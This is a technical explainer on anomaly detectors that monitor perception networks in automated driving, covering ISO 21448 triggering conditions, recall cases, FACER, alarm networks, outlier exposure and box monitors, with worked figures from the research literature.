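# Anomaly detectors built into neural networks to catch unforeseen triggering conditions

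## Triggering conditions and how an anomaly detector works

An anomaly detector for a neural network is an added component that scores how much each input differs from normal data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers add one because a trained network can fail in conditions nobody thought to test, and because its wrong answers have the same form as its right ones. The alarm lets the rest of the system switch to a safe fallback, such as slowing down or handing control to a driver.

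The idea comes from the safety engineering of automated driving, where a camera feeds images to a network that must find the road, other vehicles and people. This is the main network, which the detector monitors.

### What the main network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The first layer takes in an image's pixel values, and each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it. During training, a program runs the network on many labelled examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the outputs closer to the labels.

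A neural network's hidden layers are the layers between its input and output. In a network that recognises traffic signs, images of stop signs tend to produce similar activations in the later hidden layers, and images of speed limit signs produce a different pattern. Many detectors rely on these patterns.

The last layer outputs one score for each class. A function called softmax usually turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1, by the rule pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ). The total is 1 whatever the image shows, so a classifier with forty kinds of sign still divides the full amount among those signs when given a photograph of a sofa, and it may put 0.99 on one of them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), lists this over-confidence as one reason why engineers cannot detect failures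 directly from the output scores.

### From condition to hazard

Older safety standards for cars deal with faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. But a neural network can also cause a crash when every part works as built. The standard ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers that case under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

ISO (2022) defines a performance insufficiency as a limitation of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that "serves as an initiator for a subsequent system reaction" contributing to hazardous behaviour. Both definitions also cover a system's inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse by the driver. An insufficiency in the system and a triggering condition in the scenario cause harm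 only in combination, so a weakness in a trained network can stay hidden through years of driving.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch, 2024) uses a road sign to show how a triggering condition leads to hazardous behaviour. A car approaches a sign that orders it to stop, but the sign's design never appeared in the training data. The unseen sign is the triggering condition. The network's weakness is that it fails to generalise to such signs, because the training set contained nothing similar. It therefore fails to recognise the sign, a wrong output that the standard calls an output insufficiency. The car then does not stop, which is the hazardous behaviour. If the network instead mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also orders a stop, the car behaves correctly even though the output is wrong.

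A triggering condition need not involve an unfamiliar object. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Road signs are common on highways, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar objects could easily miss the trigger, which is whatever circumstance made this sign look like a vehicle.

### Known and unknown conditions

ISO notes that a performance insufficiency can be known or unknown at any point in a system's life, and the standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a manufacturer has to prove that the driving function behaves safely in known scenarios and show that the chance of meeting an unknown unsafe scenario is sufficiently low. Engineers who write safety arguments for anomaly detectors use the term "previously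 unknown triggering conditions" for those that nobody had identified when the system went into service.

Two crashes in Phoenix on December 11, 2023 illustrate such a condition. A driverless Waymo car struck a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle, across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. According to Waymo's account, relayed by the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International, neither car had passengers and nobody was hurt. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, Waymo said its software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that kept a persistent angle to the vehicle pulling it and did not track behind it. Waymo updated all the affected cars. Once the condition was known, engineers could add it to a test suite. It is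 hard to say whether an anomaly detector would have flagged it beforehand, since tow trucks and pickups are both familiar objects and only their arrangement was odd.

Sun glare, at the other extreme, is a triggering condition that every maker of camera-based driving systems knows about. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system, relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to give up radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to notice when the cameras could no longer see properly. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, and its *PE24031 Open Resume* cites four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or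 never detected it, while the degradation detector either missed the poor visibility or warned the driver too late. By Tesla's own analysis, an updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation continues, and in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) NHTSA asks Tesla, among other things, which reduced-visibility conditions its system cannot recognise.

Tesla's detector had an easier task than a general anomaly detector because its designers could name the conditions in advance and collect examples of them. Knowing a condition in advance evidently does not guarantee that a system will handle it. Anyone planning a driving system would expect closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, yet Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over both in November 2026, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

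### Why testing cannot complete the list

Makers can test a driving system more and restrict it to conditions they have tested, but they cannot test every input it might receive. They already restrict it to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which it is supposed to function, such as types of road, weather, times of day and traffic. An ODD describes these conditions in words, which leave out most of the variation in what a camera records. Abrecht and colleagues point out that one intersection already involves lanes, lights, signs and road users in many combinations, and that a full description would also have to include illumination, colour and texture. At the level of pixels, the possibilities are practically infinite. The unseen stop sign can therefore fall well inside an ODD that reads "urban roads, daylight, dry".

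Sampling runs into trouble of its own, as Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, makes clear with a formula. Take all the inputs that satisfy the assumptions about the operating domain and weight each by its probability on the road. The system is acceptably safe if the inputs on which it meets its safety guarantees carry at least a required share of the total weight:

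P(guarantees hold | assumptions hold) ≥ acceptance criterion

Burton concludes that engineers can never perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving, so they don't know exactly how likely each input is. In practice, they estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of tests. This treats every tested input as equally likely, so the estimate depends on how often the unknown triggering conditions happened to appear in the tests.

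Test driving can miss many triggering conditions. Suppose that a thousand different conditions exist and that each occurs independently, on average once in a million kilometres. After a million kilometres of test driving, each would still have a probability of about 37% (1/e) of never having appeared, so about 370 would remain unseen. A car would encounter one of these about once every 2,700 kilometres. Ten times as much driving would reveal nearly all of them, but road traffic also includes conditions ten times rarer, many of which would still be missed. New conditions also emerge. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many data sets and which a network would generally classify, together with their riders, as pedestrians.

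Triggering conditions that testing misses have to be caught during operation. Abrecht and colleagues suggest monitoring for unseen data as one possible measure against the unseen stop sign, and Burton lists suppressing outputs for unfamiliar inputs among the common measures.

### Kinds of unusual input

An unfamiliar input is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. The term covers several different situations, and a detector that works in one may be useless in another.

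An input can belong to a new class, for which the main network has no category. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes without a category for dogs. Every label the network could give the dog is wrong, so the fallback cannot rely on trying again to get a better answer.

Changed conditions, or covariate shift, alter a scene's appearance but not its content. Examples include fog, snow, dusk and defective camera pixels. A correct answer still exists, and noise reduction or a backup sensor may recover it. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish this from semantic shift, in which familiar objects have unfamiliar attributes or surroundings, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats when the training pictures were taken in summer. Noise reduction does not help with semantic shift.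 The backwards pickup in Phoenix seems closest to this second kind.

An attacker creates an adversarial input by modifying a normal input so that the network fails with high confidence. For example, black lines painted on a road can make a network find a lane where none exists. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, an early survey by Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), draws the main distinction between unintentional anomalies, which arise independently of the network, and adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs around the network's weaknesses and may also disguise as normal data.

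With a planted trigger, also called a backdoor trigger, the attacker starts earlier and creates the weakness, usually by altering the training data. For example, the attacker might add a small yellow square to some pictures of stop signs and label them as speed limit signs. The trained network reads ordinary stop signs correctly but misreads any that carry the square.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and leaves attacks on vehicles to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The boundary is less firm in practice. Abrecht and colleagues use an adversarial patch that hides a stop sign as an example of a triggering condition, and a detector's task is to flag strange inputs whatever their origin.

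### A score, a threshold and a place to measure

In principle, a detector could mark out the region of normal data and flag everything outside it, but Bulusu and colleagues explain that this boundary is very difficult to define among the thousands of activations of a deep network. They add that what counts as an anomaly depends on the application, since in some applications even a small deviation has serious consequences. Designers therefore use a score that should rise as inputs become more unusual, and flag inputs that score above a threshold. They can attach such a detector to a finished network without retraining the network.

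Ferreira and colleagues sort detectors that act independently of the main network by what they analyse: its input, its internal representation or its output.

A detector on the input compares the raw image with normal images. It can detect fog before the main network processes the image, but it doesn't take into account which features the main network uses, so an unusual cloud may raise its anomaly score as much as an unusual obstacle.

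A detector on the hidden activations works with the main network's own encoding of the image. One method that Bulusu and colleagues describe calculates, from the training data, the average activation vector μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how far activations normally spread in each direction. For a new input with activations h, the squared distance to a class is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

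and the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class. Dividing by the normal spread means that a small deviation counts for much in a direction where training images hardly vary, and for little where they vary a lot. The weak point is that the main network may have discarded the very detail that made the input strange.

The simplest detector that monitors the network's output raises an alarm when the highest softmax value is low. It takes almost no compute, but it misses anomalies that get a high softmax value, such as the sofa that scored 0.99.

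Engineers can set the detector's threshold without any examples of anomalies. They run the detector on normal images that they kept out of training and choose the value that 95% of the scores stay below, so it will raise a false alarm on 5% of similar images. Measuring how many anomalies the detector catches does require examples, and nobody has examples of unforeseen conditions. Researchers instead test it on stand-ins, such as images from another data set or images with artificial fog, and hope that the result carries over.

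### Measuring a detector, and the problem of rare events

Papers on anomaly detection commonly use four measures. Recall is the share of inputs the detector should flag that it does flag. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are justified. All three depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises both recall and the false alarm rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

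These measures treat anomalies as the cases to flag, but a system's designers care more about wrong answers. Ferreira and colleagues warn that some familiar inputs are harmful and that not every unfamiliar one is.

Precision has a further dependence that catches people out. Suppose that 1 camera frame in 10,000 is anomalous and that a detector has 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. In a million frames the counts are these:

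| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous frames | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal frames | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| All frames | 50,090 | 949,910 | 1,000,000 |

Of 50,090 alarms, 95 are justified, a precision of about 0.2%. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would produce about 1.5 false alarms every second, too many for a driver to tolerate or for the car to brake each time.

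The detector in this example is good by the standards of the research literature. If the scores of normal and anomalous frames follow two bell curves of equal width, 95% recall at a 5% false alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are, so it does not reveal that most of the alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be justified at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0095%, or one normal frame in 10,500. At that rate, the detector would still raise a false alarm roughly every six minutes of driving.

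Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring the detector to fire on several frames in a row. Errors on successive frames are correlated, because a harmless reflection that confuses the detector in one frame is usually still there in the next. Requiring three in a row therefore helps less than it would if errors were independent, when it would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01%. The car also keeps moving while the detector waits. At 100 km/h it travels about nine metres in the time a 30-frame-per-second camera takes to record ten frames, and a correct alarm is of little use if it arrives after the car needed to start braking. NHTSA therefore asks Tesla about timing as well as detection, including how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view and how long after that the driver gets a warning.

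## FACER: a small second network that checks the main network's features

FACER, short for "feature activation consistency checker", is an anomaly detector that classifies the main network's activations as normal or anomalous. Christoph Schorn and Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch Research introduced it in 2020, and engineers who write safety arguments cite it as an example of resilience to previously unknown triggering conditions.

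FACER is a small neural network that needs both normal data and examples of anomalies for training, whereas some monitors can be trained on normal data alone. The anomalies are artificial, made for instance by adding noise to normal images. FACER's value therefore depends on whether it also catches real anomalies.

### The features FACER uses

Most networks that process images are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. A filter in an early layer may respond to vertical edges, and one in a later layer to something like a wheel.

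FACER adds up the values in each feature map, which gives one number per filter. It does this in every layer and joins the totals into a single list. For the image classifiers in the first tests, the list had 5,704 or 5,794 entries.

Schorn and Gauerhof give two reasons for the summing. An object contributes roughly the same total wherever it is in the image, so FACER does not flag an image merely because its content has shifted or turned. A short list also keeps FACER small and reduces the data it has to receive, which helps if it runs on separate safety hardware. However, summing discards position, and a small object adds little to a sum over a whole street scene. This could make a piece of lost cargo far down the road harder to detect.

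Each total aᵢ then goes through a normalisation step:

fᵢ = (aᵢ − μᵢ) / (σᵢ + 10⁻⁸)

μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that total over the normal training images, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. After this scaling, the entries for normal images have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

In one test, the average entries of anomalous images were further from 0 than those of normal images, but the difference was small compared with the spread. Schorn and Gauerhof conclude that a simple linear classifier could not separate the two groups, which explains why they chose a neural network. Their conclusion is slightly hasty, since thousands of small differences can add up to a large one.

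### FACER's own layers and training

FACER has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and one output neuron. The output neuron applies the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 indicates an anomaly, and a threshold converts the output into a yes or no.

With 5,704 inputs, FACER has about 370,000 weights, compared with roughly 600,000 in the classifier it monitors. It still needs little computation, because it uses each weight once per image, while a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position.

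Training has three steps:

1. Engineers run the main network on normal images, record the list of totals for each and label it 0.
2. They run the main network on an equal number of anomalous images and label those lists 1. The anomalous images are either disturbed versions of normal ones or pictures from another collection.
3. A training program adjusts FACER's weights to reduce the binary cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label. This quantity is large when FACER is confidently wrong.

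The main network's weights stay fixed, so it needs no retraining and its earlier test results remain valid. But anyone who retrains the main network has to train FACER again, because the main network's activations will have changed meaning.

The same list of totals can also be used for several checks, each with its own set of FACER weights. One set might detect noise, another unseen classes, and a third hardware faults such as flipped bits in memory. Schorn and colleagues first developed the approach in 2018 to catch hardware faults.

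### Tests on noise and unseen classes

Schorn and Gauerhof tested FACER on three image classifiers, one for each of three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The classifiers reached accuracies of 94.4% on CIFAR-10, 75.1% on CIFAR-100 and 97.0% on SVHN.

The first task was to detect disturbed images. Schorn and Gauerhof applied eight disturbances, which they call noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise, which make an image grainy, and blur, altered contrast, pixelation and excess brightness. Each disturbance came in five severities, defined by a measure of the disturbed image's similarity to the original, from 0.9 at the mildest level to 0.5 at the most severe.

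When FACER trained on all eight types, it detected every one with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Training at the mildest level was enough. On CIFAR-100, a FACER trained at that level had an average AUROC that rounded to 1.00 at all five test levels. Training at the most severe level worked less well. The average on mild noise was 0.90, and the lowest score for any noise type was 0.70. Mild noise probably works better in training because it forces FACER to place its boundary close to the normal images, so more severe noise falls well outside it.

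The second task was to detect classes the main network had no category for. Schorn and Gauerhof took the training anomalies from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes. They compared FACER with outlier exposure, a method that retrains the main network.

| Normal images | Anomalous test images | FACER, AUROC | Outlier exposure, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.966 | 0.953 |
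| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.965 | 0.816 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.918 | 0.935 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The large margin in the third row calls for some caution because Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain cats, dogs, frogs and cars. These classes were new to the main network, but FACER had already trained on similar pictures labelled as anomalies. The comparison method also trained on a broad collection of web images, so this overlap may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the result is stronger evidence about recognising objects outside the main network's categories than about recognising unforeseen ones.

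### Pedestrian detection

Later in 2020, Gauerhof, Schorn and two colleagues applied FACER to a network that finds pedestrians in video from a car. The main network was trained on JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), a collection of street videos. One safety requirement was that the network should not miss an object in more than one frame out of five.

The researchers first looked for recurring errors in eight test videos, counting a frame as wrong if the network missed any pedestrian or reported one who was not there. They sorted the errors into ten categories:

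- **Missed pedestrians:** people who were partly hidden, fully visible, or camouflaged against the background.
- **False detections:** statues, trees, posts and traffic lights, various other objects, and pedestrians detected twice.
- **Label problems:** missing labels, and predicted boxes that did not match the labelled ones. In most of the mismatches, the network's box fitted the person better than the label did.

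Some causes were not obvious. The worst video from the plaza showed a snowy day, but the main problem was that the network kept missing two people who hardly stood out from the background, one of them close to the vehicle. In a street video, it repeatedly mistook a row of statues for pedestrians.

The researchers propose better training data to fix these weaknesses, and FACER for conditions that remain unknown. They did not test whether FACER raises an alarm on any of the ten categories. It may well not, because a person in front of a similarly coloured wall hardly changes the overall statistics of a street scene.

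The researchers represented unknown conditions by covering random rectangles of the test images with either plain grey or random noise. A noisy rectangle might resemble a poster or a T-shirt with a noise pattern. They measured the effect with the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over several settings of the detector's sensitivity. For pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, this rate rose from 29.0% without a rectangle to 35.5% with a grey one and 98.0% with a noisy one. The noise seemed to disrupt detection even in parts of the image it did not cover.

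For this network, FACER used 2,966 totals from 27 layers. It separated images with grey rectangles from untouched ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, although it had not been trained on such rectangles. The researchers give no AUROC for noisy rectangles, which did much more harm.

They also used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, as unfamiliar data. FACER distinguished it from JAAD with an AUROC of 0.90, both before and after they cropped the images to JAAD's dimensions. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a recall of about 57% at a 5% false alarm rate.

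The study does not report how well the main network found pedestrians in Cityscapes, so it is unclear how many of those alarms would be useful. If the network did well there, a car with FACER would raise many unnecessary alarms on entering a new city.

### Noise left out of training

An obvious objection to FACER is that a detector trained on invented anomalies will recognise only anomalies like them. Schorn and Gauerhof tested this by training FACER on seven of the eight noise types and testing it on the eighth. They trained at the mildest level and tested at all five. The AUROCs for the omitted type were:

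| Normal images | Any of the four grainy types | Blur | Contrast | Pixelation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.851 | 0.955 | 0.730 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.974 | 0.652 |
| SVHN | 0.999–1.000 | 0.866 | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.640 |

The near-perfect scores in the first column are weak evidence of generalisation. When the researchers left out Gaussian noise, for example, three other kinds of grain remained in the training set. Blur and contrast are a better test, and FACER still performed well above chance on them. Brightness was the hardest, with an AUROC of 0.65. On the bell-curve assumption, that score means FACER would catch about 14% of the brightened images at a 5% false alarm rate, although it catches nearly all of them after training on brightness.

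More worryingly, when FACER was trained on blur or altered contrast alone, its AUROC on grainy images was mostly close to 0. This is far worse than chance and means that FACER rated the grainy images as more normal than the untouched ones. Schorn and Gauerhof explain that blur removes fine detail while grain adds it. FACER had learned to treat a loss of detail as the sign of an anomaly, so it rated images with extra detail as more normal.

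In the pedestrian study, which used six noise types, FACER again detected most omitted types relatively well but had trouble with brightness. The researchers point out that the original JAAD videos already vary widely in brightness. A dark scene with strong artificial brightening can still be darker than an ordinary sunny one, so part of the difficulty is deciding whether such an image is anomalous at all.

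FACER can detect a disturbance it was not trained on if that disturbance changes the activations in a similar way to one it was trained on. Leaving one type of disturbance out of training at a time is a sensible way to test this, but the engineers who choose the eight types also choose which one to omit, and an unforeseen triggering condition may resemble none of them.

### The alarm network

*A³* (Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger, 2020) describes a similar detector made of three networks. An alarm network takes in the hidden activations of the main network, which the paper calls the target network, and outputs the probability of an anomaly, as FACER does. An anomaly network supplies artificial anomalies for training. In most of the experiments, it is a random noise generator.

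Like FACER, the design originally had a different purpose. *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (Sperl, 2023) describes it as adapted from a detector for adversarial examples.

The alarm network is larger than FACER, with layers of 1,000, 500, 200, 75 and 1 neurons, but the two differ more in their training data. FACER's training anomalies are disturbed photographs or photographs from another collection, whereas the noise generator used to train the alarm network replaces the whole input with random values. Sperl and colleagues therefore add up to 100 real anomalies and give the artificial ones a tenth of the weight in training.

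The FACER experiments distinguish known from unknown anomalies. In one, the normal data were handwritten digits from 0 to 5, and the real anomalies in training were sixes and sevens. The alarm network detected new images of sixes and sevens with an AUROC of 0.99. When the test also included eights and nines, which had not appeared in training, the AUROC fell to 0.88. Because the test set contains about equally many images of each digit, the AUROC for eights and nines alone must have been about 0.77.

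The drop was smaller when the main network was a digit classifier and the known anomalies were the letters A to E. Adding the letters V to Z to the test lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.96. On one set of network attacks, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.92 when unknown types were added to the test, presumably because the new attacks were easier to detect. But an isolation forest, a much simpler method trained without anomaly examples, reached 0.94 on that test.

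Sperl and colleagues also tried training without real anomalies. Instead of plain noise, they used improbable examples from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data similar to its training data. With the digits 0 to 5 as normal and sixes and sevens as anomalies, the AUROC was 0.98. With 4 to 9 as normal and zeros and ones as anomalies, it was 0.67, and adding twos and threes to the test lowered it to 0.61. A designer without real anomalies could not know beforehand which of these results to expect.

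### Real images as training anomalies

Designers can also use real images that have nothing to do with the main network's task. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, continue training the main network on two kinds of data at once. On normal images it keeps learning the correct class. On the unrelated images, or outliers, it learns to spread its softmax values evenly over all classes. The training objective is

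average of [−log f_y(x)] over normal images + λ × average of [H(U, f(x′))] over outliers

where f_y(x) is the softmax value for the correct class and H(U, f(x′)) measures how far the output for an outlier is from an even spread U. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. Afterwards, a low highest softmax value serves as the sign of an anomaly.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, with outliers from a large collection of web images, this raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 and reduced the false alarm rate at 95% recall from 34.9% to 9.5%. The test anomalies came from other collections, and some were very different from the outliers. For example, training a house-number classifier with photographs of natural scenes as outliers made it better at flagging emojis.

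Hendrycks and colleagues also tried noise, and their results suggest that it is not a general substitute for real outlier images. When they used noisy versions of normal images as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new anomalies. Outliers from an image generator raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, while real images raised it to 0.972. FACER's results are compatible with this. Training on noise helped it detect other noise, but Schorn and Gauerhof switched to real photographs for unseen classes.

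Variety among the outliers mattered more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier from 10 classes of CIFAR-100, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes, and adding more classes barely improved it. A sample of 50,000 images from the web collection worked nearly as well as a much larger one.

Outliers also worked better for training when they were fairly close to the normal data, because a network can separate very different ones from it by a superficial cue. FACER's success with mild noise fits that finding. But closeness alone is not enough, because training mainly on difficult outliers made detection of plain noise slightly worse.

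*GAFD-CC* (2025) argues that relying on outliers makes the method dependent on how representative they are, and can bias a detector towards the types it has trained on.

### Recent evidence on synthetic anomalies

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, offer a theory of why synthetic anomalies can help even when they look nothing like real ones. Let h₁(x) be the density of normal data at a point x, meaning roughly how common such data are there, and h₂(x) the density of the training anomalies. An ideal classifier treats x as normal when

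h₁(x) / h₂(x) ≥ ρ

for some threshold ρ. Suppose that the normal data are blood pressure readings from healthy patients and that the known anomalies are all high readings. A very low reading is rare among healthy patients, so h₁ is small. But it is even rarer among the known anomalies, so the ratio is large and the classifier calls the reading normal.

Scattering synthetic anomalies evenly over the whole range solves this. Their density then stays above some fixed level everywhere, so the ratio becomes small wherever normal data are scarce, which marks those regions as abnormal. The same reasoning may explain why FACER failed on grain after training on blur, since its training anomalies lay on only one side of the normal images.

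In tests on medical, network, image and text data, adding such anomalies improved detection for 19 of 24 anomaly types that were absent from training. For one type of network attack, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.35 to 0.79.

However, the empty space grows enormously with the number of measurements. Lau and colleagues prove an upper bound on the classifier's excess error, which shrinks more slowly with added data when there are more dimensions. In a simple case, the bound falls in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the size of the smallest of the three training samples (normal, anomalous and synthetic). With the 21 measurements in their thyroid data, halving the bound would take about 8 million times as many examples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real data are usually easier, but FACER's input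 has thousands of dimensions, and nobody can fill a space that large with synthetic anomalies.

Lau and colleagues also warn that a detector that performs well on synthetic anomalies may not perform well on unknown ones. Their classifiers usually scored perfectly on validation data with known and synthetic anomalies, but sometimes did poorly on unknown types.

In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, published in November 2026, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues measured this gap directly in a factory test. They used photographs of reusable containers, many of them worn or discoloured but still usable, and trained a simple classifier on features from a fixed, pretrained network, an arrangement much like FACER's. With synthetic defects as the only training anomalies, the classifier's AUROC on real defects was 0.65 or 0.70, depending on how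 they made the synthetic ones. With 10% of the real defects in training, it was 0.88.

The same approach had reached an AUROC of 0.995 on the textures in a standard benchmark using only synthetic defects. To find out why the results differed, Wahyudi and colleagues measured the average change that synthetic and real defects each cause in the features, then calculated the angle between the two changes. At 0°, both kinds of defect shift the features in the same direction, and at 90° the directions are unrelated. The angle was 42° for the benchmark textures and 73° for the containers. Between two halves of the real container defects, it was only 23°.

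Changing the type of noise made no reliable difference, but using the synthetic defects differently helped. Three methods that train on artificial defects inserted into images or features of intact containers, without relying on a plain classifier, reached 0.87 to 0.90 with no real defects. Wahyudi and colleagues suggest that, for these methods, a synthetic defect may only need to differ from intact material. *Learning Feature Encoder with Synthetic Anomalies for Weakly Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports something similar for graph data. Its synthetic anomalies occupy different regions of the feature space from the real ones, yet the model learns a sensitivity to disturbances that also helps it detect real anomalies.

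The most encouraging recent result comes from driving. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add unusual objects, such as penguins, to street scenes, then trained an object detector to locate them and assign them to a single extra class for unknown objects. Unlike FACER, this method changes the main network. It also slightly lowers the network's performance on familiar objects.

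On RoadObstacle, a test set of real obstacles on roads, the detector found 85% of the objects, compared with 26% for a comparable detector trained without synthetic objects. About half of its detections were false.

The researchers also checked whether the detector had only learned the objects on their list. Of the 90 kinds they painted in, 20 also occurred in the test sets. Removing those 20 from training lowered one detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, by at most 1.5 points. For a second detector, the largest drop was 3.6 points, but removing 20 kinds that did not occur in the tests lowered its score on the same test set by 4.1 points. The drop therefore seems to come from less variety in training rather than from the absence of the particular objects in the test.

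Results were weaker on RoadAnomaly, a test set of web photographs with different viewpoints and sometimes groups of unusual objects, such as a flock of sheep. The detector found 57% of the objects and made about three false detections for each correct one. Ilyas and colleagues note that their training images contained at most three synthetic objects each.

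## Outside the Box: recording the normal range of activations

A box monitor records the range of values that each neuron takes on the training images and raises an alarm when a new input pushes a neuron outside that range. Unlike FACER, it needs no examples of anomalies, so nobody has to guess what an unforeseen condition will look like. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, took the idea from program analysis, where analysts often cannot follow every value a variable might take, so they keep an interval that is certain to contain them all.

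### Building and checking the boxes

The monitor watches one or more hidden layers near the output and relies on the tendency of each class to produce its own pattern of activations there. Engineers build it after they have trained the main network:

1. They run the training images through the main network and record the watched layer's activations for every image that the network classifies correctly.
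2. They sort these records by class and divide each class into clusters of similar records.
3. For each cluster, they store the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Together these limits describe a box with one dimension per neuron.

For the second step, Henzinger and colleagues use k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its cluster. Their program increases k until adding another cluster brings too little improvement.

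The main network predicts a class for each new input, and the monitor compares the input's activations only with the boxes of that class. It accepts the prediction if at least one box contains all the activations, and otherwise raises an alarm. For example, if the network classifies an input as a stop sign but the activations fall outside every stop sign box, the monitor raises an alarm even if they fall inside a box for speed limit signs.

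### An example with two neurons

Suppose that the watched layer has two neurons and that three training images of stop signs produce the activations (0.2, 1.1), (0.4, 1.3) and (0.5, 0.9). The first neuron ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second from 0.9 to 1.3, so the box is [0.2, 0.5] × [0.9, 1.3]. The main network then labels three new images as stop signs:

| New input | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes, widened by 0.1 |
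|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign, (0.30, 1.05) | accept | alarm | accept |
| Anomaly, (0.70, 1.10) | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Anomaly, (0.22, 0.92) | accept | alarm | alarm |

With one box, the monitor catches the anomaly at (0.70, 1.10) because the first neuron's value is too high. It misses the one at (0.22, 0.92), which lies in a corner of the box where both values are low. No training image came near that corner, but the box stores each neuron's range separately, so it doesn't record which values occurred together.

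Clustering the training points removes the empty corner. With k = 2, k-means groups the first two points and leaves the third on its own, so the boxes are now [0.2, 0.4] × [1.1, 1.3] and the single point (0.5, 0.9). The anomaly lies outside both, but so does the ordinary stop sign. Widening the boxes by 0.1 on every side puts the stop sign inside one of them and still leaves the anomaly outside. In a real network, a designer has to find a suitable margin by trial and error, and may not find one that separates ordinary inputs from anomalies so cleanly.

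The number of corners in a box doubles with each added neuron. A box for 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ corners, about a trillion, so 60,000 training images leave nearly all of them empty. These empty corners matter more if anomalies land in them.

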